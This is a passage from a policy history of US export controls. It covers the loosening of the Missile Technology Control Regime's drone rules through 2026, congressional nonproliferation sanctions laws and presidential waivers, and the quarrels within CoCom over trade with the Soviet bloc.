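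India and other countries outside the regime resented it. Ozga records that India called it discriminatory and an obstacle to economic development, and some governments suspected that richer countries were protecting their own space industries. The suspicion is understandable, since members kept their space rockets and sold launch services. Speier answered that a country can use satellites without owning a rocket by paying someone else to launch them. That helps a country that wants weather forecasts but does little for one that wants an independent space industry.

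### Chemical and biological payloads

The range and payload limits suited crude nuclear bombs, but a chemical or biological warhead can be much lighter and fit on a small rocket well below both limits. In January 1993 the members nevertheless widened the regime's purpose from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction.

Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime extended the strong presumption of denial to any missile, listed or not, that a member judges the buyer intends to use to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Simply lowering the range and payload limits would have covered a good deal of ordinary arms trade, because members regularly sold smaller rockets abroad. A member must base its judgment on "all available, persuasive information", a standard quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

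The rule for small rockets depends on evidence about the buyer's intentions, which members can interpret differently, while the rule for heavier systems depends only on what the system can do. In 2003 the members also added a catch-all control, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*.

### Large drones and the presumption of denial

The founders put large drones in Category I because a country could turn one into a cruise missile. Few countries were buying such drones in 1987, so members gave up little trade. By the 2010s many armed forces wanted them, and the United States had a successful model, the propeller-driven MQ-9 Reaper, which can watch a target for hours and strike it. The Congressional Research Service names only four countries that the United States had exported Category I drones to: Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all members of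 the regime.

American officials have since loosened their application of the rule three times. The table shows how they would treat a request to buy each kind of system. All the systems in it can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

| System | 1987 guidelines | US policy from July 2020 | US policy from January 2025 | US policy from September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone slower than 800 km/h | Strong presumption of denial | Case-by-case review | Case-by-case review | Review like a crewed fighter aircraft |
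| Faster drone | Strong presumption of denial | Strong presumption of denial | Presumption kept, with more flexibility for certain partners | Review like a crewed fighter aircraft |
| Missile or space rocket | Strong presumption of denial | Strong presumption of denial | Presumption kept, with more flexibility for certain partners | As from January 2025 |

The first Trump administration tried to change the regime's rules before it changed American practice. In 2018 it proposed moving slower drones to Category II, and it pursued the idea for more than two years, including at five meetings of the members' technical experts. In July 2020 Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, announced that the United States would go ahead alone. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020) blamed the proposal's failure on stalling by some members and hinted strongly at Russia.

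Ford defended this as consistent with the guidelines. He argued that a presumption of denial is not a ban, just as a court that presumes a defendant innocent can still convict. The United States would treat the presumption as overcome for drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour, which he thought posed little risk as carriers of nuclear weapons. The old rule would still apply to cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles, advanced combat drones and the technology for making complete systems.

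He was right about what a presumption means, but the guidelines allow for rare exceptions, and a standing exemption for a whole class of aircraft is hard to call rare. The security argument is better. The Congressional Research Service cites two reports in which RAND, a research organisation, played down the danger of countries turning drones into cruise missiles. The Service also says the effect of the speed limit on proliferation is unclear.

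Joe Biden kept the 2020 policy throughout his term. On 3 January 2025, shortly before leaving office, he went further with National Security Memorandum 28. Flatoff (2025), in *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls*, reports that it relaxed a policy dating from 1993. Biden told officials to be more flexible about Category I exports to certain partners with strong export controls, and the change covered missiles and space rockets as well as drones. Members of the regime could now get help with their military missile programmes, while some countries outside it could get help with space rockets but not missiles. The general presumption of denial and the refusal to export production plants stayed in place.

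The second Trump administration revisited drone exports on 15 September 2025. The State Department said it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft, under its general policy on arms transfers. The regime has never covered crewed aircraft, although an F-16 can carry a heavy bomb much farther than 300 kilometres. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* reported that Rubio had approved the change.

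Officials openly gave commercial reasons for the change. One told Reuters that the United States would become the leading drone supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The change was expected to allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. The Reaper flies well below 800 kilometres an hour, so it had qualified for case-by-case review since 2020. Karako thinks State Department procedures for carrying out the 2020 policy had slowed such requests and attached conditions to them.

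### The argument over loosening

Karako wants to go much further. He credits the regime with doing "tremendous good" against Scud-type missiles, but argues that the conditions that made this possible have gone. In the 1980s Western countries led in the technology and could focus on a few Soviet client states. A missile programme was also a good sign that a country wanted nuclear weapons, because missiles were inaccurate and needed a very powerful warhead. Precise guidance has since made missiles and drones useful with ordinary explosives, and most armed forces now want them.

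Karako says that American export restrictions encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build up their own drone industries, and helped China find customers. His CSIS colleague Kari Bingen adds in the think tank's *MTCR Reform* (2025) that American firms need foreign buyers so that they do not depend on the Pentagon alone. Karako also argues that allies with strong conventional missiles will have less reason to want nuclear weapons.

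He would keep strict controls on rivals but replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies, and he would let some of them build the missiles too. By then, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had twice introduced a bill to remove the presumption of denial for NATO members and other close allies.

One of Karako's examples is weak. He writes that Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones rather than American ones in February 2022 because of the regime's restrictions. But the Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, and an American drone with that payload would not have faced the presumption of denial. Other American policies may have prevented the export.

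The Missile Technology Control Regime's 300-kilometre limit was based on distances on the Korean peninsula. South Korea's own missiles were already restricted to a range of 180 kilometres under a 1979 arrangement with Washington. The two governments raised South Korea's limit several times as North Korea's arsenal grew and abolished it in 2021, when South Korea could already build longer-range missiles.

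Van Diepen, who worked on the regime under both Republican and Democratic presidents, has made the fullest case against loosening it. In 2018 he warned that special treatment for drones could set a precedent for missiles, because the argument that armies now use drones routinely could also apply to conventionally armed missiles. Karako makes essentially that argument for missiles in his brief, and Biden's memorandum had already extended flexibility to them.

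His objection to the memorandum concerns space rockets. Western governments had opposed the space programmes of Iran and North Korea by arguing that space rockets and ballistic missiles are interchangeable. That argument becomes harder to make if the United States helps a friendly country outside the regime with its space rocket but refuses to help with its missiles. Other suppliers can then claim the same discretion to help their own friends, some of whom are American adversaries. Speier had raised a similar concern that exporting large interceptors would invite other members to make their own Category I sales.

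The reformers have the better case on slow drones. China and the United Arab Emirates, which are not members, have reportedly exported large drones already, and a slow aircraft is a poor way to deliver a nuclear bomb. The case is weaker for missiles and space rockets, because the physics on which the founders based the rules has not changed. Nobody can yet show whether other suppliers' restraint depends on American restraint. Iran and North Korea did not need an American precedent to supply Russia with drones and missiles for its war in Ukraine, but the more important test is how members, and nonmembers that voluntarily follow the guidelines, will behave.

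### Loosening under both parties, and the changes of 2026

In January 2026 the Commerce Department simplified its rules for drone exports to trusted allies and partners. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *США намерены упростить экспортный контроль за вооружениями* (2026) that a White House strategy for the defence industry, issued in August, left open a further easing of limits on missile technology for the closest allies. The strategy also called for keeping advanced military technology from potential adversaries.

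Arms sales more generally became a tool of industrial policy. IGCC (2026), a research institute at the University of California, describes a presidential order meant to use foreign purchases to build up American production. Officials are preparing a catalogue under the order to steer allies towards American weapons.

China, which agreed in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines, revised its drone export controls in 2026. From 18 November exporters need a licence for certain drones, engines, autopilots and related technology, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Beijing cited its nonproliferation obligations and promised to approve applications that met the requirements. China can use such rules to restrain weapons sales or to put pressure on customers, depending on which licences it refuses.

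The missile regime has proved durable in its membership and formal rules. No president has withdrawn from it, and the State Department called it an important component of American security policy even while setting aside its presumption of denial for drones. The regime's written rules on large drones haven't changed, partly because any member can block a change, but American officials apply a much looser rule than they did ten years ago. The two parties still agree with each other, now on this weaker rule. Biden kept Trump's first change and added his own, and Trump's officials then said that their second change complemented Biden's.

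This pattern partly supports the idea that the controls lasted because they cost little. Both parties accepted the strict rule on large drones while few countries wanted to buy them, and loosened it once the market became valuable and competitors were winning it. Commerce is only part of the explanation, since Biden's memorandum was also a response to allies' need for missiles against Russia and China.

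The exemption for slow drones stays closer to the regime's original aim than Biden's memorandum does, because it keeps the focus on the systems most likely to carry a nuclear weapon. The memorandum makes approval depend more on who is buying, so two countries asking for the same rocket can get different answers. Reagan's 1982 directive had allowed such differences for friends and allies, before the seven governments agreed on a stricter common standard. If buyers' alliances come to matter more than what a missile can do, the American rules will look more like CoCom's restrictions on the Soviet bloc, and countries outside the favoured group will have less reason to treat them as a standard for everyone.

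## How Congress wrote weapons controls and presidents kept room to depart from them

Presidents of both parties loosened the missile rules through memoranda and reinterpretation, without asking Congress to change a law. But Congress had written many weapons controls into statute, often with almost no votes against them. The table shows the House and Senate votes that passed three such bills. Most counts come from Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. Diamond (1998) reported the May 1998 Senate vote in *Senate Approves Sanctions Legislation Aimed at Russian-Iranian Missile Cooperation*.

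| Bill | Chamber and date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 | House, September 1977 | 411 | 0 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 | Senate, February 1978 | 88 | 3 |
| Iran Missile Proliferation Sanctions Act of 1998 (vetoed) | Senate, May 1998 | 90 | 4 |
| Iran Missile Proliferation Sanctions Act of 1998 (vetoed) | House, June 1998 | 392 | 22 |
| Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 | House, September 1999 | 419 | 0 |
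| Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 | Senate, February 2000 | 98 | 0 |
| Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 | House, on the Senate's changes, March 2000 | 420 | 0 |

By comparison, the House passed a broad export bill in 1990 by 312 to 86, according to Voteview. But a final vote comes after the bargaining, which for weapons bills was mostly about how much the president could decide alone.

### Two fights over nuclear exports

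In September 1976 Ford's officials were negotiating with Charles Percy, a Republican senator, over a forerunner of the 1978 Act. Their papers, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Nuclear Policy Statement Meeting, September 24, 1976* (1976), set out a tentative bargain. Percy would drop a clause making stricter licensing conditions binding after 18 months, and those conditions would instead become goals for negotiation with other countries. The president could overrule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when it refused a licence. Congress would then have thirty days to reverse his decision by resolution, but he could veto the resolution.

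Ford also wanted a vote on a separate bill about private uranium enrichment, which several senators were blocking. Meanwhile, Howard Baker, another Republican, was blocking the nonproliferation bill and had indicated he would follow Ford's wishes. Ford's advisers warned that holding up the bill left him "open for a charge of blocking non-proliferation legislation". The bargain did not become law that year, and the 1978 Act brought back an 18-month deadline, which applied to full-scope safeguards.

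The Senate passed its version of that Act on 7 February 1978. The same day, Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico, proposed letting the Commission waive full reviews of export licences, so that it would review a licence only once every five years. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, moved to kill the amendment and won by 56 votes to 36, according to Voteview. Most of the 36 senators who opposed his motion must then have voted for the Act, since only three senators voted against it.

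The Act also allowed Congress to reject a nuclear cooperation agreement without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. Congress could still stop an agreement by passing a law, but the president could veto the law.

William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, tried to restore the lost power in February 1984 with an amendment requiring Congress to approve these agreements. The Senate adopted it 74 to 16 over the Reagan administration's opposition. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Export Agreements* (1984), part of the environmental group's scorecard of Senate votes, says Reagan had provoked the fight by agreeing to let two European countries reprocess American fuel for 30 years without further American review. Some members of Congress had joined a lawsuit against him. Both chambers voted for Proxmire's requirement,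 but the larger export bill containing it died when their negotiators could not agree on a common text.

Opponents can stop an agreement with a majority in one chamber if Congress must approve it, but if Congress must vote to disapprove it, they need a majority in both chambers and then two-thirds of each to override a veto. The Saudi agreement did not need approval, so even if its opponents had won the 50–49 Senate vote of December 2026, they would have been far short of stopping it.

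### The missile sanctions law of 1990

Congress first set explicit rules for trade penalties on missile sales in 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* (2010). It acted largely because of the Condor II, an Argentine rocket project with links to Egypt and Iraq. Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997) recounts that firms from several countries in the missile regime had supplied the project, and Congress wanted to penalize such sales.

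Before sanctions apply under the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, the president must determine that a foreign company or individual knowingly traded in items on the Missile Technology Control Regime's list, and that the trade contributed to missiles in a country that does not follow the regime's guidelines. Attempting such a trade or helping with one also counts. A parallel section covers Americans.

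Suppose a foreign company knowingly sells navigation equipment, a Category II item, to a missile programme in such a country. The president must deny the company US government contracts and export licences for missile technology for two years. If the company sells a rocket engine, a Category I item, it loses all US government contracts and all licences for American arms for at least two years. If the president finds that a sale substantially contributed to the missile programme, he must also ban imports of the company's products for at least two years.

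The law exempts sales that a government in the regime has legally authorised, a concession to worries about applying American law abroad. The president can waive a penalty if he determines that this is "essential to the national security". He must notify four congressional committees 45 working days in advance and send them a full explanation. The notice period was 20 working days until Congress lengthened it in 1996. An administration that dislikes the likely penalty has an easier option than a waiver: it can leave the case undecided, because the law sets no deadline for the president's finding.

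George H. W. Bush's administration opposed the measure because it wanted to weigh missile sales against trade and other foreign policy interests. Bowen credits strong support from both parties with overcoming this resistance. It also helped that Congress put the sanctions in the annual defence authorisation bill, which a president has to accept or reject whole. Bush signed it on 5 November 1990, while American troops were gathering in Saudi Arabia to confront Iraq.

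Eleven days later, Bush refused to sign the broad export bill that the House had passed by 312 to 86. The bill contained comparable missile sanctions and mandatory penalties for helping other countries acquire chemical or biological weapons. In his statement, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), he endorsed the bill's main goals but objected to "the rigid way" in which it imposed sanctions. A White House official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Likely to Veto Bill on Gas, Biological Arms* worried that a veto would make the president look soft on chemical weapons. Bush tried to limit that damage by ordering the chemical and biological penalties himself, in a form that left him more discretion.

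The comparison is imperfect because Bush disliked many other parts of the export bill, including rules for the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. Still, similar missile sanctions became law in one bill and failed in the other within two weeks. Congress did the same in 1992, when it included the *Iran-Iraq Arms Non-Proliferation Act of 1992* (1992) in the next defence authorisation bill. Glenn introduced a bill on nuclear sanctions in 1991, as Rydell (1999) describes, and a version became law in 1994 as part of a bill authorising State Department programmes. The final votes on these bills are weaker evidence of support for the controls because members were also voting on everything else in them.

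Bush soon used the law he had resisted. In 1991 his administration penalised Chinese firms for selling missile technology to Pakistan, and it lifted those sanctions as part of the diplomacy that won China's 1992 promise to follow the regime's guidelines. Israel made the same promise after the administration threatened its companies with sanctions. South Africa fared worse, according to Bowen. The administration penalised Armscor, its state arms company, for receiving rocket technology from Israel.

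### Clinton's veto and the bill he signed

In 1997 reports emerged that Russian firms were helping Iran build missiles. Benjamin Gilman, the Republican chairman of the House International Relations Committee, sponsored a bill that would have required the president to name any foreign company that, according to "credible information," had helped or tried to help. Named companies would automatically have lost access to American arms, dual-use goods and government aid for at least two years, even if they had not known where their goods were going. Diamond notes that all other American nonproliferation laws had required such knowledge.

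Gilman's bill would have let the president waive the penalties if new information cleared the company or if, as under the 1990 law, a waiver was essential to national security. But it would have forced him to act on much weaker evidence, whereas the 1990 law let him decide when the evidence justified a finding. Congress also attached legislation the United States needed to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which made a veto more awkward.

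Bill Clinton vetoed the bill anyway. In his *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Legislation* (1998), he supported its aim but called the bill "indiscriminate, inflexible, and prejudicial". He objected that it would penalize a company that shipped a few grams of aluminium powder as heavily as one that made a major sale. He also feared losing Russia's cooperation just as Moscow was tightening its own export controls.

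Members of Clinton's own party led the response. The Democrat Howard Berman and several colleagues promised to fight for an override, according to RFE/RL's *Russia/Iran* (1998). The White House avoided an override by announcing penalties against seven Russian companies and institutes on 15 July, two days before the House was due to vote, according to Diamond's *Clinton Vetoes Sanctions Bill; Sets, Imposes New Sanctions on Russia*. The House then postponed the vote. Later that month Clinton issued an executive order that allowed penalties for attempted transfers and dropped the requirement that a supplier know how the buyer would use the goods. He thus accepted much of the bill's scope but kept the power to decide on each penalty.

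Bush in 1990 and Clinton in 1998 made nearly the same argument. Both agreed with Congress's aim but objected to automatic penalties. Bush, a Republican, and Clinton, a Democrat, each faced a Congress controlled by the other party. The dispute was mainly between the White House and Congress, which helps explain why a change of party in either did not threaten the laws.

In the *Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000*, the U.S. Congress kept "credible information" as the standard for naming suppliers and extended the reports to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But the president could now decide whether to penalize those suppliers, and could apply any of three kinds of penalty for as long as he wished. He didn't need a waiver to apply none, but he had to give Congress a detailed written justification, which he could classify.

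A stricter part of the Act barred most extra American payments to Russia's space agency for the International Space Station unless the president determined, among other things, that Russia was making a sustained effort to stop weapons-related exports to Iran. The rest of the Act required little of him. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton Signs 'Iran Nonproliferation Act'* reported that many members of Congress saw the law as a "gentle reminder" that they were watching.

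In his *Statement on Signing the Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000* (2000), Clinton called the final text "less problematic" than the version the House had first passed. The House passed that first version 419 to 0 and then accepted the Senate's changes 420 to 0, so its votes are almost no evidence of which version members preferred. Congress later extended the law to Syria and North Korea.

### Pakistan and the Pressler amendment

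The Pressler amendment of 1985 dealt with aid and military sales to Pakistan more than with ordinary trade, but it shows how a condition could outlast several reversals of policy. In 1979 the Carter administration found that Pakistan was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant. That finding barred most American aid under an earlier law, the Symington amendment. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States wanted Pakistan's help, and from 1982 it used presidential waivers to keep providing aid.

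According to Hathaway's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000), a 1985 amendment required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Without that certification, most economic and military aid would stop. In Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler*, a nuclear historian calls the amendment "a blessing in disguise" for Pakistan because it allowed the aid to continue.

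Reagan and then Bush issued the certificate until October 1990, when Bush could no longer do so and the ban took effect. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before, so the United States had less to lose by enforcing the condition. Pakistan's programme had also advanced, and it is hard to say how much each change mattered.

Congress then weakened the ban in stages. In 1995 it exempted most economic aid. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, members of both parties demanded the penalties that another law, the Glenn amendment, prescribed for nuclear tests. Clinton imposed them on both countries. By October, Congress had authorised him to waive many of the nuclear sanctions on them for a year, but not those on military aid, arms sales or dual-use exports.

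A year later Congress let the president waive all of the sanctions indefinitely. The provision was in a defence spending bill, so Congress used must-pass legislation to relax penalties as well as to create them. A critic in The Christian Science Monitor's *Fresh start or shameful retreat on South Asia?* complained that hardly anyone in the United States had noticed. George W. Bush waived the sanctions on 22 September 2001 (Carnegie Endowment, 2001), eleven days after the attacks that made Pakistan an important partner again.

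### Why exceptions were easier than repeal

The laws gave the president different amounts of discretion. The table shows what would happen under each law if he did nothing, and what he had to do to prevent a penalty.

| Measure | If the president takes no action | To avoid the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pressler amendment, as passed in 1985 | Most aid to Pakistan stops | Certify each year that both conditions hold |
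| Missile sanctions law of 1990 | No penalty, because there is no finding | Make no finding, or issue a waiver after about nine weeks' notice |
| Iran bill vetoed in 1998 | Companies named in a required report lose American arms, dual-use goods and aid | Issue a waiver, or produce information that clears the company |
| Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 | No penalty on the supplier | Justify the decision to Congress in writing |

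In each case except the 2000 Act, Congress made the penalty the default once the facts were established. The president could depart from it, but he had to sign a certificate or waiver that opponents could use against him. This option gave members of Congress who worried about exports or alliances less reason to vote no.

Neither party had much to gain from repeal. A president who could waive a penalty did not need Congress to abolish it, and the penalty remained useful as a threat. Anyone proposing repeal would have had to defend easier terms for companies that sold missile parts to Iran. When a rule became a serious obstacle, Congress made an exception for one country, as it did for Pakistan in the 1990s and for India in 2006.

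The votes on the Iran laws support the suspicion that members committed themselves to little when they voted for rules the president could waive. Across the two chambers, 26 members voted no in 1998, when the penalties were automatic, and none did in 2000, when most were optional. Even in 1998, the large majority who voted yes may have risked little, since the White House had already threatened a veto and Congress never voted to override it.

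But the threat of strict penalties did change how governments acted. Russia issued a series of export control decrees in 1998, and Diamond observes that each came just before Congress was due to act on the sanctions bill. Clinton penalised the seven Russian companies and institutes to prevent an override. It is doubtful that these steps slowed Iran much, since it tested a missile with a 1,300-kilometre range a week after he announced the penalties.

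Pakistan is a harder case for the sceptics, because the Pressler ban on military aid lasted too long to be an empty gesture. It applied for almost eleven years, under a Republican president and then a Democratic one, to a country that had been a close partner against the Soviet Union. Even so, the United States enforced the condition only when it needed Pakistan least. The two parties agreed that a country building nuclear weapons should lose American help unless the president had a reason to continue it, and in the 1980s and again in 2001 the reason was a war in Afghanistan.

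## Why restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc kept dividing governments

The governments that restricted trade with the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, from 1949 to 1994 never fully agreed on what the restrictions were for. All of them opposed arming the Soviet Union, but they disagreed about whether to also hold back its economy or punish its conduct. Congress and presidents fought over how strictly to punish Iran's suppliers or Pakistan, but both wanted fewer countries to have nuclear weapons and missiles.

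### How CoCom worked

CoCom had no treaty, and its founders may never have written their agreement down, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress. By 1989 its seventeen members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They met in Paris and kept their work secret, partly because publicity might have forced some governments to withdraw. Italy, where the Communist Party won almost a third of the vote, was especially reluctant to admit that it belonged. The permanent staff had about a dozen people. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, repeats a former Pentagon official's complaint that the staff copied reports on a hand-cranked duplicating machine.

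The members kept three lists. The munitions and atomic energy lists caused little argument because the military purpose of the goods was clear. Most of the work and most of the quarrels concerned the third list, which covered industrial dual-use goods such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. Members embargoed some of these goods, allowed others in limited quantities, and allowed a third group if the seller's government monitored how the buyer used the goods.

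Suppose a French company wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Soviet chemical plant in 1977. The French government would ask CoCom for an exception, and any other member could block it. In Washington, several departments would study the computer's capabilities, the buyer, and whether a country outside CoCom, such as Sweden or Switzerland, could supply a similar one. CoCom's rules called for an answer within 18 days, with extensions, but the Americans often took longer. If the computer was of American origin, the company also needed a re-export licence from the US Commerce Department. No other member claimed such control over goods its companies had already sold abroad.

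France could still approve the sale if CoCom refused, because the committee's decisions had no legal force. Members openly used this right only about a dozen times in the first thirty years. More often, a government that expected trouble did not submit the case.

### Economic warfare and its collapse

*Economic Containment* (Mastanduno 1993) divides CoCom's history into phases, beginning with the rise and fall of economic warfare in the 1950s. The length of the embargo list shows this change. OTA's estimates of its length cover only industrial goods and come from two researchers who compared national lists and interviewed officials.

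| Date | Embargoed items | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | CoCom's founding |
| January 1952 | 285 | Korean War |
| March 1954 | 265 | Before the first major review |
| August 1954 | 170 | After that review |
| July 1958 | 118 | After the second review |
| August 1965 | 161 | The narrower embargo of the 1960s |
| March 1976 | 149 | Détente, the easing of East-West tension |

At first the United States wanted to restrict goods of general industrial importance as well as those with direct military uses. Its allies hesitated because they needed to trade with the East. American officials themselves estimated that Western Europe would have to import $5 billion to $6 billion of goods from there during its postwar recovery and pay for them with exports. Norway, Denmark and Belgium also feared the strategic risks of economic warfare, since they were exposed to a Soviet attack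 and had only recently been freed from German occupation.

The Korean War made the allies more willing to accept a wide embargo. In *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988), Mastanduno connects this with a sudden fear that the Soviet Union might attack in Europe too. OTA's 1979 study gives more weight to American aid. In 1949 that aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's entire trade with the East was about $1.8 billion. In 1951 Congress tried to use this leverage through the Battle Act, which threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods. But no country ever lost aid under the act. The State Department opposed coercing allies, and the president could continue aid if ending it would clearly harm American security.

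Aid alone cannot explain the timing, because aid was highest when the list was short. The threat of war explains it better. After fighting in Korea stopped in 1953, Britain pressed for a much shorter list, and the members agreed to one in August 1954. By Mastanduno's slightly different count, they cut the number of embargoed items from 270 to 167 and the total across all three parts of the industrial list from 474 to 252. In a tacit exchange, the allies promised to enforce the remaining controls better. A stricter embargo on China, adopted during the Korean War, lasted until 1957.

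### The narrower embargo of the 1960s

Between 1958 and 1968 the members consolidated a strategic embargo. The United States mostly deferred to its partners' wish for a short embargo list and concentrated on enforcement. The most serious quarrel of those years arose when the United States tried to go further.

In November 1962 the United States asked its allies to stop selling large steel pipe to the Soviet Union, which was building the Friendship pipeline to carry oil to Eastern Europe. American officials took the proposal to NATO because they knew Britain would reject it in CoCom. West Germany, the ally over which the United States had the most influence, made its companies cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the embargo, and Italy and Japan also kept selling pipe. The pipeline opened only about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry.

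The pipe had some military value, since the pipeline supplied Soviet troops in Eastern Europe. But many Europeans suspected that Washington wanted to protect American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil. The suspicion may have been baseless, but it damaged relations, and OTA found that Europeans still remembered the episode seventeen years later.

### Exceptions and bargaining in the 1970s

Détente weakened the embargo because governments wanted more trade and asked for more exceptions. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, when computers made up 63 percent of the total. Members rejected only 31 of the 1,087 requests they considered in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. Europeans considered this hypocritical because American companies had accounted for about half of the exceptions approved between 1971 and 1975, largely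 due to their world lead in computers.

Some of the approved sales probably helped the Soviet armed forces. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for making precision ball bearings. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says these likely improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

The United States also began to tie trade to Soviet conduct. The historian Dobson describes a strategy developed during the 1960s that combined freer trade with bargaining for political benefits. Carter's advisers later proposed restricting exports that CoCom allowed, such as oil exploration equipment, to influence Moscow. American and foreign companies complained that "light switch" diplomacy made contracts unpredictable. In 1978 Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, and by the time he reversed himself nine months later, the sale was going to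 a French company.

Even an objection on nuclear grounds could raise suspicions of a commercial motive. In 1975 the United States and Britain objected in CoCom to a West German plan to build a nuclear power plant in Kaliningrad, because the Soviet Union did not accept international inspections. Bonn replied that Moscow already had the technology. The project collapsed the following year, officially over electricity supplies to West Berlin. Some people suspected that Washington had objected in order to help Westinghouse, an American reactor maker that competed with the German company.

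OTA's researchers discussed CoCom with officials and businesspeople in West Germany, France and Japan. None of the governments questioned controls on military technology, and all said they would keep their own if CoCom disappeared. They complained about controls on civilian goods, slow American decisions and the use of trade to express disapproval. West German officials did not want a German company's re-export licence to depend on the current state of human rights in the Soviet Union. A French official said more bluntly, "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter."

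### Carter's grain embargo

In January 1980 Carter restricted grain sales to punish the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan. The embargo blocked only sales beyond existing commitments. A month later the administration added phosphates, which farmers use as fertiliser. Carter justified the grain restrictions on grounds of both foreign policy and national security. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo* notes that Congress had thirty days to veto them and did not. Carter renewed them for another year shortly before leaving office.

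OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) concluded that the embargo probably cost the American economy at least as much as it cost the Soviet one. The government had to spend more to support farmers, and American exporters gained a reputation as unreliable suppliers. The Soviet Union seems to have replaced the United States with other countries as its main source of farm goods.

Farmers and their representatives led the opposition to the grain embargo. Time's *Bowing to domestic pressure, Reagan ends the grain embargo* described it as especially unpopular in the Midwest. Reagan had promised during his campaign to end it, and did so on 24 April 1981. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1981), he called it an "ineffective national policy" that placed the burden unfairly on American farmers.

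Ending the embargo also caused a quarrel. Gutman reported in *Reagan's grain decision still mystifies* that Reagan had acted against the advice of his secretary of state, Alexander Haig. NATO's secretary-general, Joseph Luns, said in a rare public criticism that the decision "plays the game as Moscow wants it". Congress, by contrast, passed legislation to protect farm export contracts and stop presidents from singling out farm goods for restrictions.

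Grain stayed largely exempt from trade restrictions when relations with Moscow worsened again. During the crisis over martial law in Poland, Reagan refused to negotiate a new long-term grain agreement but allowed sales to continue. In July 1982 he promised that farmers would not bear the burden of his Soviet policy alone, according to the Reagan Library (1982). In 1986 he defended subsidised wheat sales to the Soviet Union in a speech at the Illinois State Fair, as the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Extends Price Supports to Grain Stored on the Ground* reported. Reagan was tougher on Moscow than Carter, yet he was helping it buy American wheat. The domestic cost of restricting grain sales explains this better than any disagreement between the parties about the Soviet threat.

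### Reagan's pipeline sanctions

West Germany, France and Italy planned to import Siberian gas through a new pipeline, to be built largely with European and Japanese equipment. They expected the project to diversify their energy supplies and create business for their manufacturers. Reagan opposed it because he thought it endangered Western security. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, he restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union.

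In June 1982, after a summit at Versailles had ended in a dispute over trade with the East, President Reagan extended American restrictions on exports to the Soviet Union to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. The restrictions applied even to contracts already signed. A British manufacturer that used an American design had to choose between breaking its contract with Moscow and losing access to American goods.

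The sanctions infuriated the allies. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, shared much of Reagan's hostility to Soviet communism, but she objected that the sanctions were causing layoffs in Britain and said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister accused the United States of waging economic warfare on its allies. European governments told their companies to fulfil the contracts, and Washington penalised several companies that did. American equipment makers also lost Soviet business, perhaps permanently.

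Reagan lifted the controls in November 1982, after the allies agreed to joint studies of trade with the Soviet Union. OTA reported that even informed Americans disagreed about what the allies had promised. Some people claimed that the sanctions had significantly delayed the pipeline. Others doubted it, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the Soviet Union as almost unaffected.

The grain decision made the quarrel worse. Europeans pointed out that Reagan had lifted restrictions on the one export in which American suppliers dominated the Soviet market, and then asked Europe to give up sales of oil and gas equipment, in which it had more at stake. Reagan could reply that grain used up Soviet hard currency while a gas pipeline would earn it. That was a coherent argument for economic warfare, but most of the allies had rejected that policy in 1954.

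### Why a narrow list tends to grow

Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that controls meant to be selective rarely stay that way, for three reasons.

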